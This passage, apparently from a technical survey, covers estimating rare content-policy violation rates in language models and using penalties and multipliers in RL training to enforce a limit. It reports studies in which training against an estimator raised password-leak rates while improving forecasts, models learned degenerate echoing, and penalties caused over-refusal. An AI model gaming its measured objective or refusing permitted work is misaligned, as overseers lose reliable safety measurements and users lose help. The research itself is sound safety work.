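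A rewording of that question raised the estimate to 0.0015, above a per-prompt limit of 0.001. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, then looked at the rewording of each question with the highest estimate. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to overstate the true rate, but ordinary sampling also showed that rewording can make harmful answers more likely. When Llama-3.1-8B was sampled 100 times per question on 100 questions, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates.

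The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester often lacks. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small, fixed sets of prompts, using single-turn answers from models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. They chose prompts with a noticeable rate of misbehaviour so they could check the results, and left estimation over everyday prompts to future work.

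A developer with a limit on the average violation rate would benefit most from using fewer samples on ordinary prompts. In the example traffic, plain sampling needs about 1,200 responses to measure the 8% rate on risky prompts to within a tenth of its value, but 500,000 to measure the 0.02% rate on ordinary prompts equally well. Nobody has yet shown that a proposal distribution works well on ordinary prompts, which may produce many unrelated kinds of violations.

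Variation between prompts also limits the saving. Even if importance sampling gave the exact violation rate for every prompt tested, estimating the average over the example traffic to within 10% would take about 6,300 randomly drawn prompts, compared with 100,000 for plain sampling. Almost all the remaining error comes from random variation in the number of risky prompts drawn. A developer who knows what share of the traffic is risky can remove most of this error by sampling risky and other prompts separately.

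### When the rare event is the prompt

Sampling more responses per prompt does not help if the violations come from prompts so rare that the sample contains none of them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, isolated this problem by making the model deterministic, so that all the randomness was in the input. In their task, low probability estimation, the goal is to estimate how often inputs from a formally specified distribution lead to a given output when that probability is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

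"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. Running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs gave reference probabilities, and target tokens were chosen from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

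One family of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs, favouring tokens that make the target output more likely and then reweighting the results. The simpler version chooses each token independently. The other takes a random walk that changes one token at a time, so it can account for interactions between tokens. The simpler version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

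The other family, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations on random inputs and doesn't search for an input that triggers the event. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, in this case just before it scores the possible next tokens. The better method in this family, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations for each of n random inputs into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

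The importance sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by QLD. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton still argue for work on extrapolation, because a search for triggering inputs can fail completely. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

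Their way of scoring the methods concealed some of these failures. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this procedure with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. It also has a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss fixes that choice: an estimate ten times too low costs almost five times as much as one ten times too high.

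Without the adjustment, the input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's estimator was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, and roughly tied on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

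QLD seems better suited to checking a violation limit because it usually overestimates the violation rate, and the dangerous error is an underestimate. However, it does not provide an upper bound with a known probability of error, so it cannot replace the exact binomial bound in a final test.

Parulekar and Liu's estimator uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Splitting requires a graded score for how close a sample comes to the event. The estimator finds the score that the top 10% of samples exceed, generates new samples that all exceed it, and repeats the process with those. After three rounds, it has found a score that an original sample would exceed with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The samples are artificial activations, some of which may not correspond to any real text.

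Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to whole responses, using only each model's outputs. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations, and they ran it on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured extremely long responses and, for the open models, repetitive ones, both of which have natural graded scores. A harm score could be used for content violations, but if nearly all refusals score zero, splitting has no intermediate levels to work through. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

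*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the beginning of a response, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result based on its score. The paper's experiments are about the readability of stories written by a small model.

Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which Parulekar and Liu also used, is far from a test of a content policy. It covers single tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other, while a violation is a property of a whole response to a natural prompt. The benchmark's probabilities are also much smaller than 0.001. At a violation rate of 0.001, plain sampling with Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 calls would find about 66 violations and estimate the rate with a relative error of 12%. Low probability estimation would be more useful for a category of violation with a much stricter limit, such as one in a hundred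 million.

### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

The riskiest prompt among a million will probably be worse than the riskiest among the thousand that a developer has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. They convert each probability p(x) to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)),

and write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) predicts that the upper tail resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, in which

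ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Their Gumbel-tail method fits this straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

Suppose that, on the line, one prompt in 100 has a violation rate above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a rate above 0.1%. From the first point to the second, −ln p(x) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −ln p(x) falls by another quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

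| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest per-prompt violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If each step after the first 1,000 prompts reduced −ln p(x) by 20% instead of 25%, the forecast for a million prompts would be 2.9%. If each step reduced it by 30%, the forecast would be 9.4%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a language model had written to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

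The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities appear to have been large, which leaves less room for error on this scale. They didn't test how well the method works when the kinds of prompts change between evaluation and use.

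Later tests gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the highest rate among unseen prompts from their importance-sampling estimates. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings into 30% for evaluation and 70% for the test, so both sets contained rewordings of the same questions, and the test set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set. They also used the observed distribution of rates instead of a Gumbel fit.

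The Gumbel-tail method did worse on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

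Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Random variation in the highest test scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high with the usual fitting procedure. If the tail curves, a straight line can be too high or too low. The most serious problem for safety is a risky kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain. If one prompt in 3,000 uses a particular jailbreak, a test set of 1,000 has a 72% chance of missing it, while a million prompts in use would include about 333. A line fitted to the other prompts' scores can't predict how the model will respond to those 333.

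A forecast above a per-prompt ceiling is a good reason to investigate, but a forecast below the ceiling is weak evidence of safety. If the limit applies to the average rate instead, a developer can estimate that rate directly, without extrapolating.

### Using the estimates during training

In a training loop, importance sampling could supply both the violation rate and the gradient that reduces it. The gradient of p becomes an average over the proposal's responses,

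∇p = E_q[w(y) · v(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)].

At a violation rate of 0.001, a batch of 512 ordinary responses contains a violation at most about half the time. A batch of the same size from the balanced proposal contains about 256 violations, so the direction of improvement is much clearer.

However, the policy model changes with every update. The software has to recompute the weights under the current model, which takes one pass over each saved response, or it will keep estimating the old model's rate. Even with correct weights, the proposal can become poorly suited to the current model. Suppose training cuts the rate of violation A from 0.0008 to 0.0001 while B grows from 0.0002 to 0.0019, so the true total rate doubles to 0.002. With 100 responses, the balanced proposal's relative error grows from 10% to 28%. The lopsided proposal still produces no B in 90% of samples of that size. The estimate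 is then about 0.0001, so a developer would see a tenfold improvement even though the true rate had doubled.

Long responses make the weights unstable because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of roughly exp(0.01 × T), where T is the length in tokens. The factor is 1.2 for 20 tokens, 2.7 for 100 and 148 for 500. If a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the proposal would have to differ from the model very little, or only in a few places.

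*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) deals with staleness by training the proposal alongside the policy model. Its method, RePULSe, adds a second term to ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposal searches for responses with low reward that are still fairly probable under the current policy model, and the update makes them less probable. In limited tests, basing the search on the original model instead of the current one gave worse results.

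The first test of RePULSe used a very small model with one prompt and two-token outputs, so the total probability of a bad output could be calculated exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, but the decline almost stopped because bad outputs had become too rare to appear in the samples. RePULSe reduced the probability much further, with nearly the same average reward.

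With models of 135 million and about one billion parameters and outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens, RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very low-reward outputs. Each update took about twice as much computation as in the other methods, so Zhao and colleagues gave RePULSe half as many. The advantage depended on training close to convergence. In settings with a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better. Zhao and colleagues also expect difficulty with a model that is already safe, because the proposal would have few bad outputs to learn from. A model near a limit of 0.001 also produces few bad outputs.

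RePULSe does not estimate the violation rate, because it rescales the weights for each prompt to add up to one, which removes the information about how common bad outputs are. A developer would still need a separate estimate to decide whether the model meets the limit. RePULSe also trains a proposal model to produce bad outputs, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious harm if someone stole or released it.

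Training can also distort an estimate when the estimate is part of the objective. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a model to make its Gumbel-tail forecasts more accurate, in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. Without their safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

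Schwarzer and Niekum's safeguard ignores any part of the update that would raise a prompt's risk score. With it, training reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and in none after training. They still recommend checking a trained model with measurements that training never used.

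Training can exploit some estimators more easily than others. Wu and Hilton point out that minimising an importance-sampling estimate over inputs amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer finds inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. The estimate falls because the model handles those inputs better, although it may still fail on others. Activation extrapolation does not rely on finding real failures. Training against QLD could change how the two parts of the activations depend on each other, which would lower the estimate without lowering the true probability.

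At a limit of 0.001, importance sampling is better for monitoring than for supplying the training signal. A developer could run it on a fixed set of prompts every few hundred updates, refreshing the proposal each time, and also take a plain sample to catch violations that the proposal misses. The final test still needs plain sampling on fresh prompts, because the exact binomial bound applies to simple counts, not weighted ones.

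## Fixed penalties in the reward

The simplest way to lower the violation rate in training is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every response that the judge labels as a violation. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − λ · v(x, y),

and the rest of the training software stays the same. The developer chooses λ before training starts and doesn't change it. The calculations below assume a perfect judge unless they mention false alarms.

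### The gradient of the violation rate

The gradient given earlier, E[v(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)], follows from writing p(x) as the sum of π(y|x) · v(x, y) over all responses. Training changes π but not v, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π. Because the formula does not contain the derivative of v, the judge can be a person, a list of banned words or a model that the training software can only query.

Training software usually subtracts a baseline from the label, which reduces noise without changing the average gradient. If the baseline is the violation rate p, and p is 0.001, a violation has a weight of 0.999 and a harmless response has a weight of −0.001. One violation therefore counts as much as 999 harmless responses. As Zhao and colleagues explain, training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples that response. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because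 other responses become more probable or because the model generalises from similar bad ones.

### How often training samples a violation

GRPO trains the model to avoid violations only through groups that contain both violations and harmless responses. If all harmless responses to a prompt earn the same reward, a group of eight responses with k violations pushes the model away from violations with a strength proportional to √((k/8)(1 − k/8)), which is zero when k is 0 or 8. The table shows this strength averaged over all groups, relative to its average at a violation rate of 50%.

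| Violation rate | Groups of 8 with a violation | Steps of 512 responses with a violation | Average push, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 100% | 45% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 40% | 0.6% |

Small groups cause much of this loss. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes GRPO's gradient for a 0/1 reward using the reward's true mean and standard deviation. In that form, the push against violations is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the violation rate, so at 0.1% it would still be 6% as strong as at 50%. Most of that push is lost in practice because a group of eight is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%.

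The 40% in the table is calculated as if every prompt had the same violation rate. In the example traffic, 1% of prompts produce most of the violations, so only about 34% of steps with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt contain a violation.

A run of 1,000 steps would still sample about 512 violations, which may be enough to suppress one common kind of violation but not dozens of unrelated kinds. The groups without violations keep training the model to increase the main reward. If bolder answers get more reward, training on these groups can raise the violation rate between the rare steps that lower it.

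### How large a penalty has to be

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible model gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp((r − λv)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) derive the same exponential form in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* and show that a limit on the expected value of a score such as toxicity adds a factor of exp(−λ · score).

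Suppose that every violation for a prompt earns Δ more reward than every harmless response, before the penalty. Adding up the probabilities of each kind and dividing one total by the other removes the rescaling factor:

p / (1 − p) = p_ref / (1 − p_ref) · exp((Δ − λ)/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by exp((Δ − λ)/β). A penalty of exactly Δ only stops the reward from increasing violations. Reducing the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 means dividing the odds by 10.09, so the developer needs

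λ = Δ + β · ln 10.09 = Δ + 2.31β.

The same penalty has different effects on different prompts.

| (λ − Δ) / β | Final rate if the reference rate is 1% | Final rate if the reference rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.37% | 27% |
| 2.31 | 0.10% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 6.91 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

If Δ is zero, a penalty of 2.31β brings the violation rate down to the 0.10% limit on a prompt where the reference model's rate is 1%, but only to about 9% on a prompt where it is 50%. A developer who puts the average rate over all traffic into the formula can therefore get too small a penalty. Suppose the reference model's violation rate is 50% on the riskiest 1% of prompts and 0.5% on the rest, for an average of about 1%. A penalty of 2.31β reduces the average only to 0.14%, and reaching 0.10% takes about 2.66β.

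When β is small, the final violation rate is very sensitive to λ. Take a prompt with Δ = 0.5, β = 0.01 and a reference rate of 1%. The formula gives λ = 0.523 for a final rate of 0.1%. At λ = 0.45 the final rate would be 60%, and at λ = 0.55 it would be 0.007%. With β = 0.5, raising λ from 0.45 to 0.55 would lower the odds of a violation by only about 20%.

Nobody knows Δ that precisely, and it varies between prompts. When β is close to zero, the model almost always violates the content policy on prompts where Δ exceeds λ and almost never does on the others. The average violation rate is then roughly the share of traffic where Δ exceeds λ, so a limit of 0.001 requires λ to exceed Δ on all but one prompt in a thousand. A larger β makes the rate easier to adjust but reduces what the model can gain from training, because it keeps the model closer to the reference model.

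These formulas describe a model that has finished learning. A real run can stop well before then because training reduces violations more slowly as they become rare, so the final rate also depends on the length of training. If rewards vary among violations or among harmless responses, Δ is no longer simply the difference between the two average rewards. A small β gives most weight to the highest-reward responses of each kind, so one rare but high-reward type of violation can determine how large the penalty has to be.

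### How GRPO weakens a larger penalty

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and a larger penalty also increases that standard deviation. The table shows the scores GRPO gives to a group of eight responses: four helpful harmless responses with a reward of 1, three unhelpful harmless responses with a reward of 0, and one helpful violation with a reward of 1 − λ.

| λ | Violation | Helpful, harmless | Unhelpful, harmless |
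|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1.98 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 | −2.46 | +0.69 | −0.10 |
| 16 | −2.64 | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| 64 | −2.65 | +0.40 | +0.35 |

The violation's score cannot go below −√7, or about −2.65, so raising λ from 4 to 64 changes the score very little. The larger penalty mainly shrinks the difference between the scores of helpful and unhelpful responses. At λ = 64, the update encourages an empty refusal almost as strongly as a good answer.

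In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested larger penalties on AI agents that carry out harmless requests with software tools. In their benchmark, an agent can act on a request immediately or first check whether it is safe to do so. Each check slightly reduces the reward, and on average 12.4% of episodes contain a hidden hazard that usually makes immediate action disastrous. The table gives the share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm.

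| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, negative rewards × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

Even with penalties eight times as large, all three agents caused harm more often than before training. Where the larger penalty did reduce harm, the agents were not checking more often. Dong and colleagues attribute this partly to groups in which nothing goes wrong. In those groups the penalty has no effect, and the update still discourages checking. Standardising the rewards within each group makes this worse. If four agents in such a group check and four don't, and their rewards are otherwise equal, those that check score −1 and the others score +1, however little reward is lost by checking.

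The problem may be less severe for a content policy. The request did not show whether a hazard was present, so these agents had to give up some performance for safety in every episode. A content violation is visible in the response, and a model can often avoid it without making other responses worse.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows what standardising does to the penalty formula. Suppose that a harmless response earns 1 and a violation earns 0, that GRPO knows the exact statistics, and that each round of training reaches its optimum. The odds of a violation are then the reference odds multiplied by

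exp(−1/(βs)),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous round's model. The term 1/s takes the place of λ. It is about 10 at a violation rate of 1% and 32 at 0.1%, so the effective penalty grows as violations become rarer.

This growth makes some target rates unstable. If the reference rate is 1%, the formula implies that the rate cannot settle between about 0.14% and almost zero over repeated rounds. Once the rate drops below 0.14%, the effective penalty grows enough to push the rate down further. Real groups of eight would not behave this way, because they rarely contain a violation at such rates.

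A developer can restore λ's ordinary meaning by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues used one such method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. But a single violation with a very large penalty, or a single false alarm, can then dominate an update.

### Exact penalties

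A fixed penalty on every violation still applies when the model is below the limit, so a developer who sets λ too high pushes the rate lower than necessary. A hinge penalty applies only to the excess:

maximise average reward − λ · max(p − ε, 0).

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this kind of penalty is exact, meaning that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if λ is at least as large as the multiplier that solves the constrained problem. For identical prompts with a reference rate of 1%, that multiplier is the Δ + 2.31β derived above. Any larger λ would also give a final rate of exactly 0.1%, so the developer needs only an upper bound on the multiplier.

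Certifiable Safe RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues combined with their new classifier, applies a hinge penalty with weight λ to the mean harm score. Their theorem uses two quantities: R_max, the largest possible reward, and η, the permitted excess over the harm threshold. If λ is at least R_max/η, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the threshold by at most η. The developer can therefore choose λ without knowing the Lagrange multiplier.

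The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R_max. A model that meets the threshold incurs no penalty, so its objective is at least zero. A model that exceeds the threshold by more than η incurs a penalty greater than R_max, so its objective is negative and it cannot be the best solution. Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards as low as −R_max, but the proof doesn't cover negative rewards. Allowing them doubles the required λ to 2R_max/η.

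For a permitted excess of 0.001, the condition gives λ = 1,000 · R_max. With a threshold of 0.001, the total violation rate could still reach 0.002. To guarantee a total of at most 0.001, a developer could set both the threshold and the excess to 0.0005, which requires λ = 2,000 · R_max.

With R_max = 1, Δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the derived figure, Δ + 2.31β, is about 0.42, roughly 2,400 times smaller than 1,000. The theorem gives such a large value because it also covers cases where a tiny excess of violations earns the whole of R_max. This cannot happen with 0/1 labels. Replacing one violation with a harmless response loses at most R_max, so without a KL penalty any λ above R_max is enough, provided that every prompt has a harmless response.

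In training, Pandit and colleagues set λ to 20 rather than the theorem's value, and they did not use R_max. Even if R_max were 1, a penalty of 20 would guarantee only that the mean harm score was no more than 0.05 above its threshold, which is 50 times an excess of 0.001.

The hinge may also have made no difference. Pandit and colleagues list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but describe the harm score as a probability between 0 and 1. If training used that score, the mean score was always above the threshold, so the method was an ordinary fixed penalty.

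A hinge applied to each batch would have no effect at a limit of 0.001. One violation in a batch of 512 responses is a rate of 0.00195, which exceeds the limit, so the penalty applies in full. A batch without violations has nothing to penalise. To benefit from the hinge, a developer would have to estimate the violation rate over many batches, and that estimate could lag behind the model's current rate.

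### Results of Certifiable Safe RLHF

In their main comparison with Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues changed both the judge and the penalty method, but they also trained models with only one of the two changes. Human evaluators then assessed one response to each of 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

| Judge in training | Penalty method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
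| Safe RLHF's cost model | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF's cost model | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty improved safety by 10.5 percentage points with the old judge and 20.5 with the new one. Helpful safe answers also became more common, so the model did not simply refuse more. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, ranked the four models in the same order. A similar experiment on Pandit and colleagues' own prompts gave safe rates of 64.0%, 70.3%, 75.3% and 93.6%.

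In this experiment, the fixed penalty may have worked better because it was stronger than the multiplier in the other runs, rather than because it was fixed. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison at equal strength. The experiment also doesn't test a limit of 0.001. The best model failed on 17 of 200 jailbreak prompts (8.5%), and even zero failures on 200 prompts would show only that the failure rate was below 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

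Pandit and colleagues also compared a penalty that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed penalty of 30. With the smaller penalty, nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts scored as safe. All responses did with the larger penalty, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. The penalties differed in size and in whether they varied, so the two runs give only a rough idea of the useful range.

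### Sensitivity to the weight and over-refusal

*TherapyGym* (2026) reports a clearer test of the weight, comparing penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 in GRPO training of therapy chatbots. Without a penalty, the chatbots' therapy skills improved, but the violation rate was 0.43, compared with 0.13 at a penalty of 0.1. The researchers chose 0.1 because penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. They note that these larger penalties made the total reward negative early in training. A negative reward alone should not matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, so a likelier cause is that the penalty outweighed the differences in skill. Even a violation rate of 0.13 is 130 times a limit of 0.001, and the researchers found no stable penalty that would lower it much further.

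Several moderate penalties can also add up to an excessive one. In *RLNVR* (2025), penalties for repetition, copying the prompt and other faults together outweighed the positive reward, and the model learned to echo simple text. The researchers cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping their total below half the typical positive reward. That rule suits faults of style, but it could make a penalty on violations too small to work. If a violation adds more than half the typical positive reward, the gain Δ exceeds the penalty λ and training increases violations.

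A fixed weight on refusals has a similar problem. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a vision-language model to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests. The reward included a term for safety and a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the two had about equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers then gave safety a much larger weight.

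In theory, a penalty with a perfect judge does not favour refusals over helpful harmless answers, because neither is penalised and the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. False alarms push the model towards refusing, since a judge is more likely to flag a detailed answer about medicines than a refusal. If the model cannot predict which wording the judge will flag, a false-alarm rate of a lowers each answer's reward by λ · a on average. At λ = 1,000 · R_max, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% cancels R_max, the full reward for the best possible answer, so the model earns more by refusing. The theorem's large penalty would therefore require an extremely accurate judge.

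Adding harmless prompts to the training mixture can counteract over-refusal if the reward favors helpful answers to them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) added such prompts to its safety training solely to prevent over-refusal, and its models avoided it. It also used a relatively large β, tuned to keep the KL divergence near 0.1 nats per token. That still allows about 10 nats over a 100-token response, which is far too much for the KL penalty alone to keep violations rare.

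GRPO also lacks a signal when nearly all responses to a prompt are violations. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), adding safe reference responses raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.34% to 49.74% during training of Qwen3-8B. Two further components, meant to preserve the model's usefulness, cut over-refusal on XSTest from 14.40% to 1.20%. These figures suggest that a safety reward needs support from other parts of training, although they don't isolate the effect of the reward's weight.

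Even a well-chosen weight may not suit every kind of prompt. *Every Sample Counts* used the same fixed weight for safe and unsafe prompts in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. The weight suppressed refusals of safe prompts more than necessary but did too little to encourage refusals of unsafe ones. A developer could give the two groups different weights, but would have to find both by trial and error, and do so again whenever the reward, the judge or the prompt mixture changed.

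## Multipliers that adjust the penalty during training

A developer who uses a fixed penalty has to find λ by trial and error. Training software can search for it instead, raising λ while the model is over the limit and lowering it while the model is under. The search follows from the Lagrangian of the constrained problem,

L(π, λ) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (p − ε).

Updates to the policy model increase L, and updates to λ decrease it. While λ stays fixed, λε is a constant, so the policy model faces the same penalised reward as before. When p exceeds ε, a larger λ makes L smaller, so λ goes up. Each round of training therefore has two steps:

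1. Update the policy model on the reward r(x, y) − λ · v(x, y).
2. Measure the violation rate p̂ in the batch and replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (p̂ − ε)), where η is a step size.

λ can settle only where the violation rate equals the limit, or at zero if the model meets the limit without a penalty. Take the earlier example of identical prompts with a reference rate of 1%, Δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05. There λ would settle at about 0.42, and the developer would not need to know Δ. That value is also a price: loosening the limit from 0.001 to 0.002 would improve the objective by about 0.0004.

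Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier in the same way, but uses the mean harm score. *Every Sample Counts* points out that both methods apply one multiplier to all examples, a weakness they share with a fixed penalty.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave an update for a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches a threshold, and proved that the update converges. In each round, the algorithm simulates N episodes with the current agent. It updates the agent's parameters using the gradient of each episode's log-probability, weighted by the episode's ordinary cost, plus λ if the episode reached the threshold. It then subtracts the limit from the share of episodes that reached the threshold, multiplies the difference by a step size,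 and adds the result to λ. If each episode is one response and a judge labels the violations, these are the two steps above without the KL penalty.

The theorem guarantees that the agent converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal solution as the number of updates goes to infinity. It assumes that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, that action probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and that at least one possible agent does strictly better than the constraint requires (Slater's condition). A language model with a cap on response length can meet all three assumptions.

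The assumptions about step sizes are harder to satisfy. The step sizes for the agent and for λ must both shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The step size for λ must also become negligible compared with the agent's, so that the agent has effectively finished adapting to each value of λ before λ changes. Real runs stop after hundreds or thousands of updates, often with nearly constant step sizes. In their driving experiments, Girgis and colleagues updated the multipliers at the same rate as the model.

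The theorem also gives no bound on violations during training or on the number of updates needed. Chow and colleagues demonstrated the method on deciding when to buy goods at a fluctuating price, with a limit of 5% and 500,000 simulated episodes per update. Even with a violation rate of 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain about 500 violations, whereas a batch in language-model training usually contains only a few hundred responses.

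### Noise at a limit of 0.001

Suppose each update uses 64 responses. A batch with no violations lowers λ by 0.001η. A batch with one violation has a measured rate of 1/64, or 0.0156, and raises λ by 0.0146η, which takes about 15 clean batches to undo. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, 94% of batches are clean, so λ usually drifts down and occasionally jumps up. The table shows how this changes with batch size.

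| Responses per update | Updates with no violations | Change in λ after no violations | Change in λ after one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97% | −0.001η | +0.030η |
| 64 | 94% | −0.001η | +0.0146η |
| 512 | 60% | −0.001η | +0.00095η |
| 4,096 | 1.7% | −0.001η | −0.00076η |

A higher λ also has no effect until the next violation, which comes about 16 batches later on average with 64 responses per batch. By then λ may have fallen back to its previous value.

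The step size η has to balance how quickly λ adjusts against how much it reacts to chance violations. If the violation rate stays at 1%, λ takes about 46 updates to rise from zero to 0.42 with η = 1, and about 460 with η = 0.1. But with η = 1, one chance violation raises λ by 0.0146, which at β = 0.05 would eventually lower the violation rate by a quarter.

The penalty formula gives a rough idea of the best possible result. Assume that the policy model adapts fully to each new λ, with the odds of a violation proportional to exp(−λ/β). With n responses per update, the true violation rate then fluctuates around the limit with a relative standard deviation of about

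v = √(η / (2nβ)).

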